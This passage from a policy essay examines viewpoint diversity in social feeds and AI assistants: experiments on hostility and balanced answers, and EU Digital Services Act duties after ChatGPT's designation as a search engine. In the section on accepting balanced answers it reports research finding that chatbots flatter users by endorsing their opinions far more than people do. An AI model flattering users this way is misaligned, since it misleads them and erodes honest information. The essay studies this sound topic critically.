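People's own opinions didn't change, and the differences in hostility were gone when the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later. The effect on hostility in the last row also disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly recognised the chatbot's position.

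These results complicate the case for a viewpoint requirement. Hostility fell most when people talked with someone from the opposing group who agreed with them, as when a landlord talks with a tenant who also opposes the rent cap. The landlord comes away liking tenants more, but she has heard no new argument. Balancing a summary usually means adding an opponent who disagrees, and the evidence that this reduces hostility is the weakest of the three.

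A landlord who supports the cap would bring her a new viewpoint and narrow the gap, though mostly by making her feel less warmly about other landlords. An assistant could mention such people where they exist, but it shouldn't suggest they are typical.

Opposing arguments don't seem to harden opinions much either, at least when they come from an assistant. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the chatbot barely changed opinions on a universal basic income among 1,422 people, nearly all of whom started out on the opposite side from the chatbot's. Bail and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to be careful about feeds full of politicians, but a much weaker reason to leave the tenants' case out of an answer about rent control.

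### What users of feeds give up

Companies will want to know whether people leave when a feed shows them other views. In the main result of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Average daily desktop use was about five and a half minutes on Facebook, two on Reddit and three on X.

The headline figures almost exactly match those for the two bridging rankers alone, so they may be a poor guide to the other three. The results for each ranker are safer to use. Add News cut time on Facebook by 23 seconds a day and may have added about 11 seconds on X, and total time across the three platforms hardly changed. Diverse Approval cut time on X by about 30 seconds a day. A company that makes its money from attention could probably accept Add News, though losses of a few seconds per user add up across a billion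 users.

The rankers also worsened users' experience. Participants reported whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. The combined score for these answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations. That is also tiny, but the statistical evidence for it is stronger than for the fall in hostility. Of the five rankers, Add News had the largest effect on both hostility and users' experience.

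The researchers don't know why. News is often gloomy, and the blog post suggests that reading more about the other side may simply be "a downer". The added posts came from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, and pushed posts from friends further down. The team also couldn't test the rankers on users and improve them first, as a company would. If that is the main reason, the drawback should shrink as developers refine the rankers, but it won't if people dislike the news itself.

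### Whether people accept balanced answers

Much of the evidence suggests that people prefer agreement. Kim and colleagues found that participants were most satisfied with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, and most willing to have another such discussion after talking to it. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports field experiments in which bots followed real users, some of whom blocked bots from the other party.

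Users also prefer agreeable assistants, according to research by Cheng and others that Ghosh and colleagues cite. Chatbots in that research endorsed users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situation, and users trusted the agreeable chatbots more. Some of the research concerned personal conflicts, where people may want sympathy more than when they ask about the news. But a company that trains its assistant on users' ratings would have to work against this preference.

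People seem to care much less about where an answer comes from. Yang looked at 1,534 cases in which a user compared two AI search answers, both citing news outlets, and chose the better one. Neither the outlets' political leaning nor their quality was significantly linked to the choice. Users mainly preferred longer answers.

This suggests that a company could broaden its sources without annoying users, but it also means that users' ratings won't push companies to do so. The evidence is weaker for politics, because most of the questions weren't political and only about 1% of the citations went to right-leaning outlets, which left little variation to detect.

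Jonathan Stray also led the most direct test of balanced answers, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In it, 7,434 Americans rated answers to questions from real Reddit posts on 20 divisive issues, such as gun control, abortion and the minimum wage. Each participant first gave a position on an issue, then read one answer without knowing which model had written it or how. Some answers were a model's normal reply, some argued for one side, and some were balanced, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs.

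| Type of answer (all by GPT-5.4) | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for the reader's side | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Normal reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argued for the other side | 0.47 | 0.48 |

On a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve), participants' approval was about 0.06 lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side. The difference almost disappeared when they rated how fair the answers were. Readers evidently like hearing that they are right, but most can tell that a balanced answer is fair.

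Some losses were much larger than the average. When the answer included both sides, conservative approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberal approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. The balanced answers gave each side a paragraph, so the researchers attribute these drops to readers who objected to seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote about a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." People who feel this way might well switch to an assistant that agrees with them, and they may care more about the issue than most.

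The experiment also can't show what people would do over several months. Each participant rated four answers to other people's questions and couldn't switch to a rival assistant. A company could learn more by giving a random group of users a balanced default for six months and counting how many turned it off or left.

This evidence best supports the aim of fair representation. That aim requires only that tenants' arguments reach a landlord in a form that tenants would accept, whether or not she becomes kinder or better informed. GPT's normal replies left a gap of 0.12 between the two sides' approval. The balanced format reduced it to 0.01, with a fairly small drop in readers' satisfaction. The questions were about values, where each side has a claim to be heard, so the result doesn't support adding a second side to a question of settled fact.

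Approval from two sides can still leave out a third group, such as the lodgers without a contract. The definition in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* allows for more than two groups, but someone has to recognize the lodgers as a group and ask whether they approve.

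## What EU law requires

In the European Union, the company that runs an assistant has the first responsibility for noticing when it leaves out a group such as lodgers. The *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires the largest online services to look for society-wide harms, reduce them and let outsiders check their work. It does not require them to show a particular mix of viewpoints.

These duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the European Commission (the EU's executive) has designated them. Smaller services have only the law's lighter, general obligations.

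### From risk assessment to outside research

Article 34 requires a company to assess the *systemic risks* of its service at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Two of the listed risks concern viewpoint diversity: harm to fundamental rights, which include "the freedom and pluralism of the media", and harm to "civic discourse and electoral processes". An assistant that relied on a single newspaper for every answer about housing would raise the first risk. If it cited twenty newspapers but took only the landlords' argument from each, the second risk would probably fit better, since media pluralism usually means a range of outlets.

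Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. Examples in the text adopted by the Council of the European Union (2022) include redesigning the service, testing and adapting its algorithms, and giving users more information. The company chooses the measures but must consider their effect on fundamental rights. For example, if it stopped answering questions about rent control, it would have to consider what readers would lose.

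Under Article 37, the company must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the company has a month to adopt a plan for carrying out the auditor's recommendations or to justify not following them. The auditor judges whether the company met its obligations, so a company whose assistant still gave lopsided answers could pass if it had studied the problem seriously and taken reasonable steps.

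Article 38 gives users at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone is like or wants. On a social network, that could be a chronological feed. In the Meta experiment, the chronological feed had almost the same ratio of like-minded to opposing posts as the algorithmic one, so Article 38 gives people more control but not necessarily more viewpoints.

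It is unclear how Article 38 applies to chatbots. In *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore, Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, asks when a chatbot contains a recommender. The DSA defines a recommender as a system that an online platform uses, but Article 38 also mentions search engines. If Article 38 covers ChatGPT's memory, the resident could ask for an answer that ignores her two flats. That would help against sycophancy but not against a slant that affects everyone.

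Article 40 gives researchers access to the companies' data. A national regulator vets the researchers, checking among other things that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. It then tells the company to provide the data they need to study systemic risks. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers can also get data that is publicly accessible on a service without full vetting. This second right is very useful for studying public posts, but less useful for studying chatbots, which write each answer for one person.

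None of these articles sets a target mix of viewpoints or a minimum level of diversity. The DSA requires companies to assess risks to pluralism. It doesn't require search results to be pluralistic, although the Science Media Center Germany told journalists that it did when introducing comments on the law. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections come closer to a standard. They recommend that companies give users meaningful control over their feeds, with due regard to media diversity, and base AI answers about elections on reliable sources where possible. But the guidelines aren't binding, and they don't specify how much diversity is enough.

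### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. Its search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI has confirmed that its EU figures count only people who use ChatGPT for search, according to PYMNTS.

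The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", so a written summary can count as a search result just as a list of links can. In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission classifies ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers this classification defensible and expects other chatbots with similar search functions to be designated once they have enough users.

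The Commission could have tried to call ChatGPT a platform, like Facebook. Platforms are generally not liable for posts because users write them. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that a model's output is somebody else's material.

The search-engine label has a similar weakness. Bassini points out that the DSA covers only intermediaries, which are supposed to be neutral about content that others produce, whereas a chatbot appears to write its own. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own gains protection from a balance rule in the US, and it might use the same claim in the EU to argue that the DSA doesn't apply.

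The deadline for OpenAI to comply is January 2027, according to the European Commission's notice, though news reports gave different dates, including the end of November. OpenAI's new duties have therefore not started yet, and the Commission doesn't seem to have announced anything further about them since early September. Mast notes that missing the deadline brings no automatic penalty. The Commission would have to act, and could eventually fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

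The public might not see OpenAI's first risk assessment until the spring of 2028. Companies must publish their assessments within three months of receiving the audit report, and the first audit can take place up to a year after the duties begin. The first group of services, which the Commission designated in April 2023, published their first assessments in November 2024.

### Answers without a web search

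When the resident asks "Does rent control work?", ChatGPT may answer from what it learned in training. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If that still holds, more than half of its answers might fall outside the designation.

Stan, relaying a report by Politico, says that a request to name the candidates in a local election, for example, should be covered, while a conversation about whom to vote for might not be. A narrow reading has a precedent, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. Before ChatGPT was designated, the legal expert Barata warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of its features are strictly search. He thought the law would need to separate tools that help people search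 from those that deliver elaborate answers.

Lorente and Gardhouse argue for a broad reading of the DSA's definition of a search engine. They say a model trained on much of the internet stores and retrieves knowledge in a way that resembles a search index, and meets the same need. The resemblance is real, but the definition requires a service that lets people search websites, and a model answering from memory doesn't do that.

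Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) offer a better argument in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Article 34 covers risks from a service "and its related systems", so the chat function could come under the risk assessment even if it isn't a search engine. The Commission also says it can now investigate ChatGPT's functions and, where applicable, "any related system". Its announcement names ChatGPT without separating search from chat.

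The narrow reading would also have an odd result: if two neighbours asked ChatGPT the same question about rent control and it searched the web for only one of them, the law would cover only that answer. The other answer would get less scrutiny, even though it might have no links for the reader to check.

### What a pluralism assessment would contain

Article 34 of the DSA lists five factors that a company has to consider, but the DSA provides no template for assessing pluralism. The table applies these factors to answers about a rent cap.

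| Factor | What could go wrong in an assistant |
|---|---|
| Recommenders and other algorithms | Search queries, ranking or passage selection drop the tenants' case |
| Content moderation | The assistant refuses to quote angry posts about evictions |
| Terms and conditions | A ban on political uses stops a tenants' union from drafting leaflets |
| Advertising | A landlords' association buys space beside answers about rents |
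| Data practices | The assistant uses its memory of someone's two flats to choose arguments |

Vermeulen and Lemoine report that a few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe.

Article 34 also requires the company to consider deliberate manipulation. For an assistant, that should include partisan sites that pose as local newspapers to be cited.

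The company would then need evidence, which it could get by running the kind of audit described earlier on its own assistant, with web search on and then off. It could publish the questions, the list of viewpoints and the target it chose.

The assessment would have to cover more than one language, because Article 34 requires attention to regional and linguistic differences. Suppose ChatGPT leaves out the tenants' main argument in 10% of its answers to 200,000 questions in German about housing votes, and in 80% of its answers to 2,000 such questions in Estonian. The omission affects 20,000 answers in German and only 1,600 in Estonian, but someone who asks in Estonian is eight times as likely to get a one-sided answer. The assessment has to reflect both the severity and the probability of a risk, so it should report both the number and the percentage of affected answers in each language.

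AI assistants may also threaten pluralism by drawing readers away from publishers, a risk that examining only the assistants' answers would miss. If the only newspaper that covers a city council closes for lack of readers, assistants can't summarise the reporting it would have done. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites figures from the data company TollBit that put click-through rates from chatbots 95.7% below those from traditional search. A publishers' trade group circulated that number, and publishers have an interest in a high one.

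Finally, the company would choose remedies and test whether they work. If it added a neutrally worded search, it could repeat the questions to see whether the tenants' argument appears more often. It should also check that the change hasn't added sceptics to answers about vaccines. Article 34 also lists harm to public health as a systemic risk, so the DSA gives companies a legal reason to avoid both false balance and one-sidedness.

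A company could try to comply by doing much less. For example, OpenAI could point out that its models cited 707 news outlets in Yang's data and call the risk to pluralism low without examining what the answers said.

### What companies have done so far

Google Search has been under these rules since 2023. AI Overviews are part of Search, so Google has to assess the risks of its AI summaries, even though its Gemini chatbot had not been designated under the rules when ChatGPT was.

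Civil society groups have been unimpressed by platforms' risk assessments so far. After the first round, a coalition stressed that a variety of journalistic sources helps combat disinformation and that platforms must not overlook it, according to IMS's *Digital Services Act Risk Assessment feedback*. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* reviewed what Google, Meta, TikTok, X and LinkedIn published about civic discourse and elections in November 2025 and found no substantive progress since the first round.

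The Commission and national regulators gave a more favorable assessment in their first joint overview of systemic risks. They identified "massive risks" but considered the companies' management of them generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms*. The overview drew on information from the companies themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

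Companies can also lower a risk by having their assistants say less. In 2024, a year of many elections, Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer. This prevents false answers about candidates, so it would count as a success in a risk assessment that measured only errors, but voters who ask those questions get no viewpoints.

Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin, is using Article 40 to investigate whether AI Overviews undermine media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research in which Google users were almost half as likely to click on a link when they saw an AI summary. That gap could partly come from the kinds of question that produce a summary rather than from the summaries themselves, and Google's records could help researchers separate the two effects.

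Even a clear result could show that news sites lose readers, but not whether the summaries leave out the tenants' case. Researchers could use the same article to ask Google for a sample of summaries on contested questions and the pages its system retrieved for each. They could then see which arguments the system had found but left out, which nobody outside Google can see now.

### The Media Freedom Act and German law

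The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, comes closer to defining pluralism. CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism in Florence, points to a passage that describes it as the possibility of having access to "a variety of media services and media content". This standard concerns what people can access rather than what they actually see, so a tenants' magazine that anyone could find online would count towards it even if no AI assistant ever cited it.

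Under the Act, a very large platform must generally give a recognised news outlet its reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting the outlet's content for breaking platform rules. This doesn't cover ChatGPT, because the Commission classified it as a search engine rather than a platform. The Act also requires EU countries to examine how media mergers affect pluralism, which merger regulators have often ignored. Those rules don't apply when an AI company changes which outlets it cites, because that isn't a merger.

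Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among its federal states that took effect in 2020, goes further. It applies to *media intermediaries* with more than a million monthly users in Germany. These are services, such as search engines and social networks, that select and present other publishers' journalism. They must publish the main criteria they use to select and rank material, and they must not discriminate against news outlets that depend heavily on them for visibility. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its own criteria without good reason, or if those criteria unfairly and systematically hold an outlet back.

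An assistant might publish relevance and reliability as its criteria but quietly favour newspapers it has paid for. A tenants' magazine that met both criteria but never appeared could then complain to a state media authority. This right is firmer than anything in the DSA, and officials could enforce it without deciding which views on rent control deserve space. But it protects outlets rather than viewpoints, so it would do little for lodgers who have no magazine.

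The treaty may not cover AI summaries, because its definition leaves out services that combine other publishers' work into a single product of their own, which an AI summary arguably does. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2023, in a case about an Austrian law, that a member state can't impose general duties on a whole category of online services based in other member states. Google and OpenAI both run their European businesses from Ireland, so they could use that ruling to challenge the German rules.

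### Whether the duty is too vague to enforce

Critics have complained about the DSA's vagueness from the start. AlgorithmWatch's *Making sense of the Digital Services Act* (2023) found it "very unclear" how companies should assess risks, because the Commission had published no guidance. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that the listed risks allow many interpretations, and that disinformation became a central risk through years of discussion among experts, not because the text clearly required it.

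Pluralism is at least as open to interpretation. A company could find little risk to pluralism using Helberger's liberal model but would find a serious risk using her critical model, and it could cite Article 34 for either assessment.

Vagueness could also give officials too much power. *Searching for Answers* supports designating chatbots but warns that the Commission is both a political body and the enforcer of these rules. If an assistant repeated criticism of the Commission's policies, an annoyed Commission could decide that the assistant endangers civic discourse. The free speech objection therefore still applies in Europe, though it is weaker than in the United States because the DSA doesn't require balance.

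In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The Commission could find these breaches without deciding what a healthy public debate looks like, which suggests that precise duties are easier to enforce.

*Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* argues that public bodies such as the Commission shouldn't define systemic risks in detail, because they are directly bound to respect freedom of expression. It says the Commission should instead run a procedure, a "virtuous loop", that lets civil society refine the standards over time. For example, OpenAI might begin by counting the outlets its answers cite. A tenants' union and a university could then show that the answers leave out arguments those outlets had printed, and the next auditor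 could ask why OpenAI hadn't measured those omissions.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants officials to set the mix of views. It is less convincing as a description of what has happened, because Liberties and EPD saw little change between the first two rounds of reports. In its feedback, the digital rights network EDRi urged companies to initiate contact with outside groups and researchers in future, so the feedback loop clearly wasn't working well. But the detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect only in October 2025, a few weeks before the second set of reports came out, so outsiders had hardly any chance to use them.

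The Commission could make the duty firmer without choosing a mix of views. Article 35 lets it publish guidelines on particular risks. These could recommend that makers of AI assistants test them on contested questions in every official EU language, publish the questions and the omissions they find, and ask the groups concerned to judge the answers. A company that then did no testing would struggle to show that it had assessed the risk "diligently", as Article 34 requires.
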